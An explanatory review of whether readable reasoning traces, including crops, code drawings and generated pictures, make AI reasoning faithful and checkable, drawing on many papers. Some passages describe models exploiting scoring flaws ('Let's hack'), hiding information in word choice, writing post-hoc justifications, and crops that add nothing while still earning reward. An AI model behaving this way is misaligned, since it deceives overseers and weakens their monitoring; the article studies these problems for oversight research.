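# Readable reasoning steps in AI systems, and whether pictures make the reasoning transparent

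## What a readable reasoning step is, and what transparency would require

A reasoning trace is everything an AI model produces between a question and its final answer. Early traces consisted almost entirely of sentences. Some systems now also include programs, cropped or marked-up photographs, sketches and newly generated pictures, all of which a person can look at. The hope is that the trace records how the model reached its answer, so that a person can find a mistake in the reasoning instead of merely accepting or rejecting the result. Whether it does depends on how the model produced the trace and how the trace affected the answer, and nobody can determine either just by reading it.

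A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text so far passes through a stack of processing layers, and at each layer the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. The model uses the hidden state at the top of the stack to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A written trace of step-by-step working is also called a chain of thought. Any language model may write one if a user asks, and Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe a newer class of "reasoning models" that developers train to write at length before they act or answer. Nothing in the token-by-token procedure guarantees that the sentences in a trace describe the calculations in the layers.

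A vision-language model takes images and text as input but writes only text. It can still add an image to its trace by writing a crop command or a drawing program. Separate software runs the code and returns the resulting image to the model as input. A unified multimodal model can both read and generate images. An image that enters the trace in either way is a visual step.

### A glove in a photograph

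*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user asking an agent (here, a model that can run code and use the output) to name the material of a glove in a picture of street food. The agent writes a short Python program, runs it, gets an image back and answers. The program only loads the original photograph and displays it again, without cropping, zooming or enhancing it. A comparison model that also receives the photograph but reasons only in text answers correctly on its first attempt, without running a program.

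To someone reading the trace, the agent appears to have taken a closer look at the image. Guo and colleagues point out that a tool call in a trace shows only that the call took place. In the agents they tested, the call usually supplied nothing the answer needed. They had an AI judge label thousands of such traces and instructed it not to count a plain redisplay of the original image as new information.

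The other model's success with the glove question shows that the original photograph was enough to answer it, but this example alone doesn't establish whether the agent used the second copy. Finding out would require removing the copy and seeing whether the agent's answer changed.

### Five properties of a step

"Transparent" covers several properties, and a reasoning step can have some of them without the others. The redisplayed photograph, for example, is clear and perfectly accurate, which makes it an excellent reasoning step by some standards.

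| Property | A step has it when | The redisplayed glove photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | a person can understand what it says or shows | Yes |
| Grounded | what it says or shows is true of the input image or question | Yes: it is the input image |
| Faithful | it reflects the computation that produced the answer | Doubtful, and nobody has tested it |
| Checkable | a reader or program can find out at reasonable cost whether it is right | Yes, by comparing two files |
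| Monitorable | an observer reading the trace can detect a given property of the model's behaviour | Partly: the code reveals that the agent did no image processing, but not how it arrived at its answer |

Legibility is the easiest of these to achieve. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade written traces from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). Five leading models of the time each averaged above 97% of the maximum score on hard problems they had answered correctly. The rubric is designed not to measure the quality of the reasoning, so a trace with confused reasoning can get full marks if a person can follow it.

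A legible step can therefore be false. In *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) show a model that has to give the colour of a bicycle in a photograph. It writes, in plain English, that the bicycle is yellow, but the bicycle is a different colour and there is a yellow bus next to it. Conversely, converting a correct description of a chart to Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, makes it unreadable to people but leaves every statement in it true. When Emmons and colleagues applied this and similar changes to real traces, legibility scores fell from near the maximum to half the maximum or less.

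A step can just as easily be faithful without being grounded, or grounded without being faithful. Suppose a model misreads a 3 on a price tag as an 8, writes "8" in its trace, adds 4 and answers 12. The step is false of the image but faithful to the computation, so anyone who compares it with the tag can see exactly where the model went wrong. Now suppose the model has the right total from the outset, perhaps because the question resembles one in its training data, and writes out a correct addition before stating it. The addition is grounded, and every line can be confirmed with a calculator, but it isn't faithful because the model didn't use it to get the answer.

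Faithfulness also doesn't make a step checkable. For example, a model might be given a photograph of a room and have to work out which window a visitor would see from the far door. It generates a picture of the view from that door and reads the answer off it. Even if the answer depends entirely on the generated picture, a person who has only the original photograph, taken from the other side, may have nothing to compare that picture with.

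Monitorability depends on who is watching and what they are watching for. Korbak and colleagues note that models that exploit flaws in a scoring system often write things like "Let's hack" in their traces. A monitor can catch this, even though the same researchers regard traces as incomplete records of the computation. In principle, a trace could be monitorable without being readable. If a model's traces were twice as long whenever it guessed, a program could flag the guesses by counting tokens, without interpreting the text. Conversely, even if a model did use a crop to read a number plate, the crop would not help an observer find out whether the model also relied on a hint in the question.

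Legible reasoning traces can still be hard to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a review of company reports, quotes Google DeepMind as finding its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than earlier models, although its written traces remain legible. The review also quotes OpenAI's report of a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Good legibility scores from 2025 are therefore weak evidence about how much a monitor can learn from the traces of current models.

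### Two meanings of "faithful"

Research on pictures uses "faithful" in two senses, and Li and colleagues are unusual in naming both. They use *perceptual* faithfulness to mean that the steps match the evidence in the input, and *behavioral* faithfulness to mean that the trace reflects the decision process behind the output. "Grounded" is a plainer word for steps that match the image, and using it leaves "faithful" for traces that reflect the computation.

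Much of the work on images uses "faithful" to mean only that a step is grounded in the image. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) call a step faithful if it accurately reflects the visual content. They recognize that the trace may play no part in producing the answer, and one of their diagrams shows information going directly from the model's hidden states to the answer, with the trace as a separate justification. But their score compares steps with the image, so a trace could score perfectly even if the model used none of its steps to reach the answer.

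The preference has a practical reason. A researcher can check a sentence against a photograph, but Li and colleagues describe a model's internal dynamics as inaccessible and so do not target behavioral faithfulness. They justify this choice by hypothesizing that traces faithful to the image will tend to be faithful to the decision process too. They may often be right, but the glove is an awkward case for the hypothesis because a step that copies the image is already as faithful to it as a step can be.

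Li and colleagues have just distinguished the two when they blur them in the bicycle example. They class that trace as behaviorally faithful because its steps agree with the final answer, "Yellow and no cars". But we would expect this agreement whether the model derived the answer from the steps or settled on the answer early and then wrote steps to fit.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need an intervention, an experiment that changes one step and measures the effect on the answer. They might change "yellow" to "green" in the trace, or swap a crop of the glove for a crop of the pavement, and let the model finish. If the answer changes to match, it depended on the step. In some experiments, researchers instead insert a picture they made themselves and know to be correct, which papers call an oracle image. This gives an idea of how well the model could do if its visual steps were perfect.

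### Post-hoc explanations

An explanation is post hoc if the answer it explains did not depend on it. A trace can therefore appear before the answer and still be post hoc, if the model would have given that answer whatever the trace contained. A post-hoc explanation may also be correct in every line. If a step is faithful, a relevant change to it should change the answer. This test is good but imperfect, because a model might use a step and still reach the same answer another way when someone removes it.

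The term has an older and wider meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word, and found two competing ideas behind it. One is transparency, which concerns how the model works. The strictest version, simulatability, requires that a person given the input and the model's parameters could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. A weaker version, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A training method can also be transparent, for instance if it is proven to converge to a single solution. The other idea is post-hoc interpretation, which covers whatever else people can extract from a trained model, such as verbal explanations, visualisations and examples the model treats as similar. Lipton's category is wider than the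 definition above because a visualisation made afterwards may well pick out something the model relies on.

By Lipton's stricter standards, a readable trace leaves a large neural network about as opaque as before, because no one can step through billions of parameters by hand. At most, a trace could make the network partly decomposable by providing a few intermediate points that people can understand, and only if the computation actually goes through those points.

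Lipton also warned that verbal explanations can mislead. He describes research in which one model chooses the moves in a game and another, trained on human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. Training rewards the second model for sounding like a player, so its commentary may be convincing but have little to do with why the first model moved as it did. Lipton compares this with hiring and college admissions, where journalists and social scientists have found that talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

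Davies and Bearman describe two ways a trace can be unfaithful besides post-hoc explanation. The text may work as scaffolding, where the model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens but the words do not describe that computation. Or the model may hide information in word choice or word order, where an ordinary reader will not notice it. Pictures could also work as scaffolding, since a model might benefit from the additional processing that an extra image brings even if the image's content plays no part.

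### Why a convincing explanation is not evidence of a faithful one

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier papers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the model's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible interpretation as one that is convincing regardless of whether the model was right or the interpretation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will act on reasons that the model never used, which may be worse than having no explanation.

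Testing whether an explanation helps people does not show whether it describes how the system reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what its decision rested on. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users soon find the highlighted content words more convincing, trust the system in the right cases and do better at their task. The highlights help them tell when the output is correct, but have nothing to do with how the system decided.

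Asking readers whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning does not work either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Readers can instead judge whether the explanation resembles how they would have reasoned. Comparing a trace with an expert's solution has the same problem. The comparison can reveal whether the steps are correct, but a model can make errors no expert would, and a faithful trace of such an error ought to look strange.

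There is some evidence on the other side. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility and measured faithfulness on two datasets, but notes that the sample is small. The plausibility ratings came from another AI model, GPT-4o, and the correlation seems to reflect differences between models, with the larger ones writing better explanations. If it holds up, it might be a reason to expect more faithful explanations from one model than from another. It would not help a reader tell which of two equally persuasive traces from the same model the answer depended on.

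So faithfulness has to come from tests on the model, and these rest on assumptions of their own. Jacovi and Goldberg found three in the literature they surveyed:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

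None of them is safe in general, and Jacovi and Goldberg explicitly do not vouch for the last. They also warn against exempting a system from testing because its designers call it inherently interpretable, a claim they think needs the same tests as any other.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is shorter and simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information and will fail to match the process for some inputs. They call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs. This seems right for visual steps. A crop might decide the answer when the question is about small print on a label, but have no effect when it is about the colour of a bus that fills half the frame.

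One graded measure, in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), has a second model read the first model's answer to a question and predict how the first model will answer a slightly altered version. The score depends on how much the second model's predictions improve when it can also read the trace. This is a sensible proxy, though a trace could score well by conveying the model's habits without describing the computation. Different proxies rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary across tasks and models, and calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

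### What would have to be true

The claim to test is that a readable picture in the trace lets a person check the reasoning. Researchers more often presuppose something like it than argue for it. Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, note that chain of thought is in wide use as a way of making models that handle images more interpretable, and Uppaal and colleagues write that traces "promise greater capability and transparency". Pictures have an obvious appeal here. A person can take one in at a glance and, if it is a crop, hold it against the original. For the claim to be true, however, all of the following have to hold:

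1. The person can tell what the picture shows and which part of it bears on the question.
2. The answer depended on what the picture shows. If a different picture in the same place would have led to the same answer, then checking the picture is not checking the reasoning.
3. The person can find out at reasonable cost whether the picture is right. That is easy for a crop, harder for a diagram with many measurements, and sometimes impossible for a generated view of something the input does not show.
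4. The rest of the trace covers the way from the picture to the answer.
5. People who have the picture catch more wrong answers than people who have only the question and the answer.

Transparency does not require a picture to be grounded. A wrong picture is useful to a checker if the model used it, because it shows where the error is. An accurate picture that the model never used can do harm if it leads the checker to stop looking.

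The fourth condition corresponds to what Emmons and colleagues call coverage in written traces, which means that the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to arrive at the same output. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) shows why this condition matters. People may understand snapshots of a model's intermediate states (variable transparency) without being able to reconstruct from them how the model got to its output (algorithmic transparency). DiffusionGemma is a Google DeepMind model that repeatedly revises a whole block of tokens instead of writing from left to right, and between revisions it passes along lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. The team found that it could reduce these lists to the candidate tokens with a probability above 3% without hurting performance, and that most of the remaining candidates were guesses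 at the final wording. This made the snapshots largely readable, but the route from one to the next remained hard to follow because any token can change at any revision and later words can influence earlier ones. A reader could likewise understand each of three pictures in a trace without being able to work out how the model got from one to the next.

Davies and Bearman ask AI developers for something similar to the fifth condition. They want companies to publish how well a monitor performs with the written trace and how well it performs with only the model's actions, since the difference shows how much access to the trace helps. Meeting one condition does not show that another is met. For example, an intervention may show that a model used a picture, but people may still fail to notice what is wrong with the picture. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the same point about written traces in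 *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, using their own four-property scheme.

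## How models produce visual and other readable steps

Whether a step can meet these conditions depends partly on how the system makes it. Software crops a photograph by copying its pixels, so a person can trust that the crop matches the original. When the model generates a picture itself, no outside process ensures that the picture is accurate.

The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into three stages by how much the model does for itself. Its example is fitting a new sofa into a cluttered room. At the first stage, the model calls ready-made tools such as an object detector and a distance estimator. At the second, it writes a program that draws a floor plan and tries out arrangements. At the third, it generates a realistic picture of the rearranged room and checks it for problems, such as a blocked pathway. Su and colleagues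 present this progression as growing autonomy. It also makes the reasoning harder for a person to check, because at each stage less of the work is done by software that behaves predictably.

| Format | What makes the step | How it gets back to the model | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured text | The model | It is already part of the text | Every statement |
| Crop | Software, at coordinates the model chooses | As a new input image | The coordinates and the crop |
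| Drawing by code | Software, running the model's program | As a new input image | The program and the drawing |
| Generated picture | The model | As image tokens already in the sequence | The picture, after decoding |
| Image-only reasoning | A typesetting program or image generator, working from a written explanation | As an input image | The picture and the text behind it |
| Latent visual step | The model | As lists of numbers | Nothing readable |

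### Structured text

A model can write out the contents of an image as text before reasoning about them, for example as a table, a scene graph (a list of objects and their relations, such as "cup, on, table") or a grid of keyboard characters. These are all ordinary tokens, so the model can use them to predict the next token without any extra components.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, use a maze problem that shows what such text exposes. The model receives a picture of a maze with a red dot at the starting point and the letters A, B, C and D on other squares. It also receives a list of moves (down, left, left, up, up) and has to name the letter where they end. Without the walls, and with S for the start, the squares involved look like this:

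```
A . B
C D S
. . .
```

The researchers trained one version of their model to write down the layout and then track its position. The model counts columns from the left and rows from the top, starting at zero. A correct trace puts A at [0, 0], B at [2, 0], C at [0, 1], D at [1, 1] and the starting point at [2, 1]. It then gives the position after each move: [2, 2], [1, 2], [0, 2], [0, 1], [0, 0]. The last position is A's square, so the answer is A.

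A person can compare the layout with the picture and check the moves by arithmetic. Another version of the model wrote only its own positions. Its moves are just as easy to check, but its trace goes straight from [0, 0] to the answer, so a reader cannot see where the model placed A.

A written layout can also reveal a misreading of the picture. Li, Wu and colleagues ran a similar task, FrozenLake, in which a character crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice. Wrong coordinates for the holes caused 90.8% of the layout-writing model's mistakes. Anyone could have found these errors by comparing the coordinates with the picture.

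### Cropping and zooming

Vision-language models often miss small details in large photographs, so developers give them a tool for looking at part of an image again. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), o3 could crop, zoom in on and rotate a user's images while reasoning. OpenAI did not disclose how this works internally. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model that does something similar, and explains how it works and how it was trained.

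DeepEyes works in a loop:

1. The model writes some reasoning and then a request to the zoom tool. The request contains four numbers, which fix the top-left and bottom-right corners of a rectangle, and sometimes a label such as "the apple on the desk".
2. Software cuts that rectangle out of the image and returns it.
3. The crop joins the sequence, after the original image and all the text so far. The model then asks for another crop or answers.

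A person can inspect the coordinates, the crop and the text around them, which can be enough to locate a mistake. In one failure that Zheng and colleagues report, the model first identifies an awning as green. It zooms in to check, but its second crop misses the awning and shows a blue area instead. The model then changes its answer and gets it wrong.

Zheng and colleagues did not give the model worked examples of zooming to imitate. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Their model made 16 attempts at each question, and the score for an attempt τ was

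$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + \mathbb{I}[R_{\text{acc}}>0]\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

The first term rewards a correct final answer, and the second penalizes badly structured output. The third is a bonus for zooming at least once, which the model gets only if its answer is correct. When the researchers left the bonus out, the model soon stopped zooming. When they gave the bonus for wrong answers too, the model kept zooming a little but never learned to zoom more.

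No term in this formula depends on what the crop shows. A model that works out the answer from the whole photograph, crops a patch of sky and then answers correctly scores as well as one that finds the answer in the crop. Zheng and colleagues did consider zooming when they chose the training questions about fine detail, keeping only those that a model could solve with the correct region in view. But they selected these questions before training, and a model may stop needing the crop as it improves.

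Zhao, Zhang and colleagues repeated the DeepEyes training in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) and found evidence of this. On V*, a test about small objects in large photographs, the model's accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3% during training, but its descriptions of the crops got worse. When a crop did not contain the object being asked about, the model still described that object as present 51.7% of the time early in training and 100% of the time by the end. This is a failure of grounding, although Zhao and colleagues call it unfaithful. It is a good reason to suspect that the final answers did not depend on the crops, though it does not prove it.

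Rewarding a model for cropping the right place does not ensure that its answers match what the crop shows. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes one such scheme, CodeVision, which includes a reward for improving the crop's overlap with the target. Training also rewarded another model, CodeV, for zooming into the target region. Yet when Zhao and colleagues gave CodeV crops that contained the object, it denied seeing the object in 87.9% of them.

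Their own remedy is to train on a question only while the correct crop still helps:

$$\text{acc}(I, V^{+}, q) - \text{acc}(I, q) \ge \delta$$

Here *I* is the whole image, *q* the question, *V*⁺ the correct crop and δ the smallest improvement that counts. The researchers measure both accuracies on the current model, so they drop a question once the model can answer it without zooming. They also reward correct answers without a crop when the question does not need one. The resulting model judged correctly whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time, while DeepEyes scored 50.0%, the level of chance.

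### Drawing with code

In *Whiteboard-of-Thought*, Menon, Zemel and Vondrick (2024) prompt a model to write drawing code for Matplotlib, a plotting library, or Turtle, which moves a pen around a page. They then give the finished drawing back to the model. The model needs no examples or additional training because it can already write such code.

Menon, Zemel and Vondrick tested drawing as a reasoning step on questions that are posed in text but require vision, such as recognizing a word spelled out in large letters made of smaller characters. They compare a language model given this text art to a person who hears it read aloud. Drawing the text art gives the model an image that shows the shapes of the large letters.

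Visual Sketchpad, another system from 2024, uses sketches as a visual chain of thought. Li, Wu and colleagues classify it as relying on external tools such as code interpreters and specialized vision models.

For the maze, a model could place the four letters on the page, put the pen at the starting point and continue with this Turtle code:

```
# down, left, left, up, up
for heading in [270, 180, 180, 90, 90]:
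    setheading(heading)
    forward(50)
```

Here the model has only copied the moves. Turtle computes where the pen ends up, and the model finds the answer by looking at which letter the line reaches. With Matplotlib, the model might instead list the coordinates of the whole route and plot a line through them. It would then have solved the maze before drawing anything, and the picture would add nothing. The two drawings could look identical, so a person would have to read the code to know which method the model had used.

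Su and colleagues describe such code as a transparent and verifiable record of the model's thought process. That description fits the drawing, since anyone can run the program again and get the same picture, but it fits the model's interpretation of the picture less well. In the text-art tests, Menon, Zemel and Vondrick found that most errors came from visual perception. A model can therefore write a program that draws the correct picture and still misread the picture. Some systems avoid this by taking the answer directly from the program's output.

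### Pictures the model generates itself

A unified multimodal model can draw without outside software. Li, Wu and colleagues built their version, Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought (MVoT), on Anole-7B, a model that handles pictures much as it handles text. An image tokenizer converts a picture into a series of visual tokens from a fixed list called a codebook. The model can write these tokens one after another, as it writes words, and they stay in the sequence, where later steps can use them. A decoder turns the tokens into pixels so that a person can see the picture.

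The researchers trained the model on traces that alternate between words and pictures. For the maze, it first writes "Go down" and generates a picture of the maze with a red arrow from the starting point to the square below. Each later picture keeps the existing arrows and adds another. After five moves, the arrows lead to A.

A person can follow this route at a glance and see whether it crosses a wall, which the list of coordinates doesn't show. But the pictures contain no explicit statement that the model has reached [0, 0] or that A is there. To check them, the person has to compare each picture with the previous one and see whether the new arrow is right and nothing else has changed.

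Getting the model to draw accurately took a change to the training. Language models normally learn to predict tokens by minimizing cross-entropy, a penalty that depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct token. This is a crude measure for pictures. If the correct token stands for a white patch, an off-white one would hardly matter and a black one could look like a wall, but cross-entropy treats the two mistakes alike. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore add a *token discrepancy loss*:

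$$\mathcal{L}_D = \sum_{i=1}^{n} S_{t_i} \cdot P(t_i)$$

*P*(*t*ᵢ) lists the probability that the model gives each codebook entry for the *i*-th image token. *S* lists the distance between the correct token and each codebook entry, which is the mean squared difference between the numbers that represent them. The formula multiplies each probability by the matching distance, adds up the results and repeats this for all *n* image tokens.

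Suppose the codebook had only three entries and the correct one was white, with off-white at a distance of 0.01 from it and black at a distance of 1. If the model gives white a probability of 0.6 and off-white 0.4, the distance penalty is 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. If it gives the 0.4 to black instead, the penalty is 0.4, a hundred times as large. Cross-entropy is about 0.51 in both cases. The model trains on the sum of cross-entropy and the distance penalty.

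Li, Wu and colleagues report that the model drew 93.4% of maze moves correctly with the new loss and 63.9% without it. Their measure of stray marks elsewhere in the picture fell from 0.49 to 0.10. They could score the mazes automatically but not FrozenLake, because its drawings contain too much detail. A person would have similar difficulty, since small changes in the background are common and most mean nothing.

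MVoT's training rewards the correct next picture, whereas DeepEyes's rewards the correct final answer. MVoT's approach encourages grounded pictures but does not force the answer to depend on them. In a further experiment, GPT-4o wrote the verbal steps and was then given the fine-tuned model's pictures. GPT-4o may well have used those pictures, but they cannot be a record of its earlier computation, because another model drew them.

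In *Thinking with Generated Images*, Chern, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that mazes don't show what generated pictures are good for, because text can completely describe every state of a maze. They use visual steps to help a model make better pictures. When asked for a picture of several objects, the model may generate each object separately and then combine them. Or it may generate a first attempt, critique it in writing and revise it.

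A person can inspect these steps fairly easily by comparing each picture with the request and checking whether the revision fixes the faults in the critique. But the critiques may not reflect what the model itself noticed, because it learned to produce them from training examples that Chern and colleagues had a different model, QVQ-72B-Preview, write.

### Reasoning as a single image

In *Optical Reasoning*, Bian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ask whether images could replace the written trace altogether. They turn a written explanation into one picture and give it to a model along with the question. In the typographic version, a typesetting program lays out the explanation as a page, trying different column widths and font sizes to use the space well. In the graphical version, the image generator Nano Banana 2 redraws the explanation as a series of panels with diagrams and the most important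 formulas.

The typographic version is mainly a way to save tokens. Bian and colleagues estimate the cost of a picture of height *H* and width *W* by counting tiles of 32 by 32 pixels:

$$N = \left\lceil \tfrac{H}{32} \right\rceil \left\lceil \tfrac{W}{32} \right\rceil$$

A picture 320 pixels high and 640 pixels wide therefore costs 10 × 20 = 200 tokens, however many words it contains.

In most of the experiments, the explanations came from existing datasets. The researchers removed the final answers and switched off the models' own reasoning. These experiments therefore tested whether a model could use someone else's reasoning when it was shown as a picture. In a follow-up test, GPT-5.1 wrote the explanations itself, which is closer to what "reasoning in images" suggests. The words still came before the picture, so a person who wants to check the reasoning might as well read the words.

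Compression can also make the picture useless to people. On a set of algebra problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when it was given a picture averaging about seven tokens in place of 95 tokens of text, and it did better than with the full text. A picture that size has about 7,000 pixels, probably too few for a person to read a 95-token explanation. Bian and colleagues suggest that coarse but informative cues survive the shrinking. It seems at least as likely that the model was not reading the steps in any ordinary sense.

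The graphical version adds errors of its own. In one geometry problem, the generator drew a red line to mark an important diagonal but put it in the wrong place. The written explanation did not have this mistake, so the picture was less reliable than the text it was based on.

### Steps no person can read

Some designers leave out the readable picture. In latent visual reasoning, the model produces lists of numbers where another system would insert a crop or a drawing, and feeds them back into its own processing. A system called CLEAR uses a related approach, in which the model generates an image but never decodes it. The next step works from the image latents, the numbers a decoder would have turned into pixels. In the maze problem, a person would see only the question, perhaps some text, and the letter A.

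One reason to keep intermediate steps latent is that pictures take many tokens. Chern and colleagues note that Anole needs 1,024 tokens for each image, which they consider relatively efficient. At this rate, five pictures of a maze take 5,120 tokens, while the coordinates for the same five moves fit on a few lines. Latent steps can be much shorter than pictures, and the system does not have to decode them.

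Rendering also loses information. Li, Wu and colleagues found that converting a FrozenLake picture into tokens and back blurred or altered fine details, even before any reasoning. To make their model more tolerant of this, they put training images through the same conversion up to ten times. A system that passes on its latents directly avoids this loss. From the designer's point of view, rendering a readable picture then takes a lot of extra computation and helps only an observer, if there is one.

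So far, latent steps may contain little hidden visual reasoning. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that latent tokens in current methods carry very little visual meaning and act more like placeholders. The model seems to bypass them, though they could still help by giving it extra computation. The paper instead has the model describe the imagined changes to the image in words, which would make the step readable again.

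### What users of commercial systems see

Anyone who runs an open model such as DeepEyes can read its whole trace, including the image crops, but customers of the large AI companies see much less of their models' traces.

OpenAI's developer guide, which in November 2026 recommended GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, states that reasoning tokens are not visible through the company's programming interface (API). Customers pay for these tokens and can see how many were used, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Developers can pass earlier reasoning back to the model in a later request, but only as encrypted data that they cannot read. By contrast, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that developers who host gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, can return the raw reasoning trace to their users.

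OpenAI also offers "concise" and "detailed" summaries of the hidden reasoning. In a post on the company's forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a developer called JD42 reported that the "concise" setting had stopped returning anything. The person who replied acknowledged that the documentation was inconsistent.

Anthropic has moved towards showing less of its models' reasoning by default. Its *Adaptive thinking* explains that the API returned a summary of the full reasoning for Claude 4 models unless the developer chose otherwise. The company said it summarized the reasoning to prevent misuse. Its documentation states that from Claude 5 onwards, the API omits the text by default, and developers have to ask for a summary. The *Migration guide* warns that Claude Opus 5 otherwise returns an empty "thinking" field.

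A summary puts another step between the reader and the computation. Even if the answer depended on every line of the trace, the summary might omit an important line or obscure a mistake. Experiments on raw traces therefore cannot establish that the summaries customers read are faithful.

Access to the visual steps depends on who runs the tool. A developer who connects a cropping program to a model has every request and crop, because their own software does the cropping. If the AI company runs the tool, it decides what to display. When OpenAI launched o3, which it has since withdrawn from ChatGPT, it showed the model reading a photographed notebook. The demonstration displayed several images labelled "Analyzed image", with short first-person passages between them. One passage describes loading the photograph, finding the writing upside down and rotating it. The next describes loading the photograph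 and finding the writing upside down again, then cropping the lower part. The passages read more like overlapping summaries than a continuous record, but the images at least let a viewer see that the rotation took place.

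## When the answer has to pass through the readable step

Developers can sometimes guarantee that an answer depends on a readable step by giving the system no other way to reach an answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model that has to find the perimeter writes that the third side is 13 cm and then answers 30 cm. Two arrangements could produce this trace:

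```
A.  question ---> step ---> answer

B.  question ---> step ---> answer
       |                      ^
       +----------------------+
```

An arrow means that one thing can influence the next. In A, the part of the system that gives the answer receives only the step, while in B it also receives the question. Language models normally have arrangement B, because they predict each token from all the text so far, including the question. Adding pictures does not change this. In *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026), for instance, the model gets the original image and question again along with every marked-up image.

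With *q* for the question, *s* for the step and *a* for the answer, the probability of an answer in each arrangement is

$$\text{A:}\quad P(a \mid q) = \sum_s P(s \mid q)\,P(a \mid s)$$

$$\text{B:}\quad P(a \mid q) = \sum_s P(s \mid q)\,P(a \mid s, q)$$

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines chain of thought in the second way. In that formula, the last factor can be the same for every *s*. The probabilities of the possible steps then add up to 1 and drop out, so the step doesn't affect the answer, and the system is exactly as accurate as one that never wrote a step.

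If the steps in A were decorative, *P*(*a* | *s*) would be the same for every step, and the answer would not depend on the question. The system could then do no better than always giving the most common answer, so any system of type A that does better must be using its steps.

Cutting the direct path guarantees that the answer depends on the step, but not that it depends on what the step means to a person. A system could in principle write "the third side is 13 cm" when the answer is 30 and "the third side measures 13 cm" when it is 31, then take the answer from the choice of verb.

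### Programs that compute the answer

An interpreter that runs code is a good way to rule out such tricks, because anyone can look up what each instruction does. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues have a language model translate a question into code with comments. Ordinary software then runs the code and returns the answer. For the triangle, the model might write:

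```
# find the third side
c = (5**2 + 12**2) ** 0.5
# add up the sides
answer = 5 + 12 + c
```

The interpreter never receives the question. If someone changes the legs to 6 and 8 in the code, the answer becomes 24.

This guarantee covers the instructions but not the comments, which the interpreter ignores. Labeling the result as an area in a comment, for example, would not change the answer from 30. How the model got from the question to the code is also as opaque as anything else it writes. It may have worked out the total in its layers and then written a program to match, or it may have written only `answer = 30`. A reader has to compare the code with the question, which is easy for a triangle and harder for a long word problem.

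ViperGPT, which Surís, Menon and Vondrick introduced in 2023, applies the idea to images. When a user asks how many muffins each child in a photograph can have if they share equally, the language model writes a program that uses separate vision models to find the muffins and the children, then counts both and divides.

If a developer displays the boxes that the muffin detector returned, a person gets a picture that the answer depends on, since the program counts those same boxes. The person can easily spot a missed muffin but can't see why the detector missed it. ViperGPT's programs can also pass a question about part of the image to a vision-language model. A program that consisted only of such a call would be readable but would explain almost nothing about how the model reached its answer.

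### Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. A person who trusts the checker can therefore rely on a proof without reading it, but still has to read the statement it proves. For the triangle, this could be:

```
theorem perimeter (c : ℕ) (h : c^2 = 5^2 + 12^2) :
    5 + 12 + c = 30
```

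The checker cannot test whether this answers the user's question. It would also accept a proof that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, which assumes the length of the third side.

A proof also doesn't have to resemble the way the model found the answer. The model may have recalled the result and looked for a proof afterwards. If a system publishes only answers with accepted proofs, the proof determines whether an answer appears, but perhaps not which answer the model proposed. Such a proof is enough for checking whether the answer is right, but less useful for predicting how the model will handle the next problem. Proofs are also rarely available for questions about photographs.

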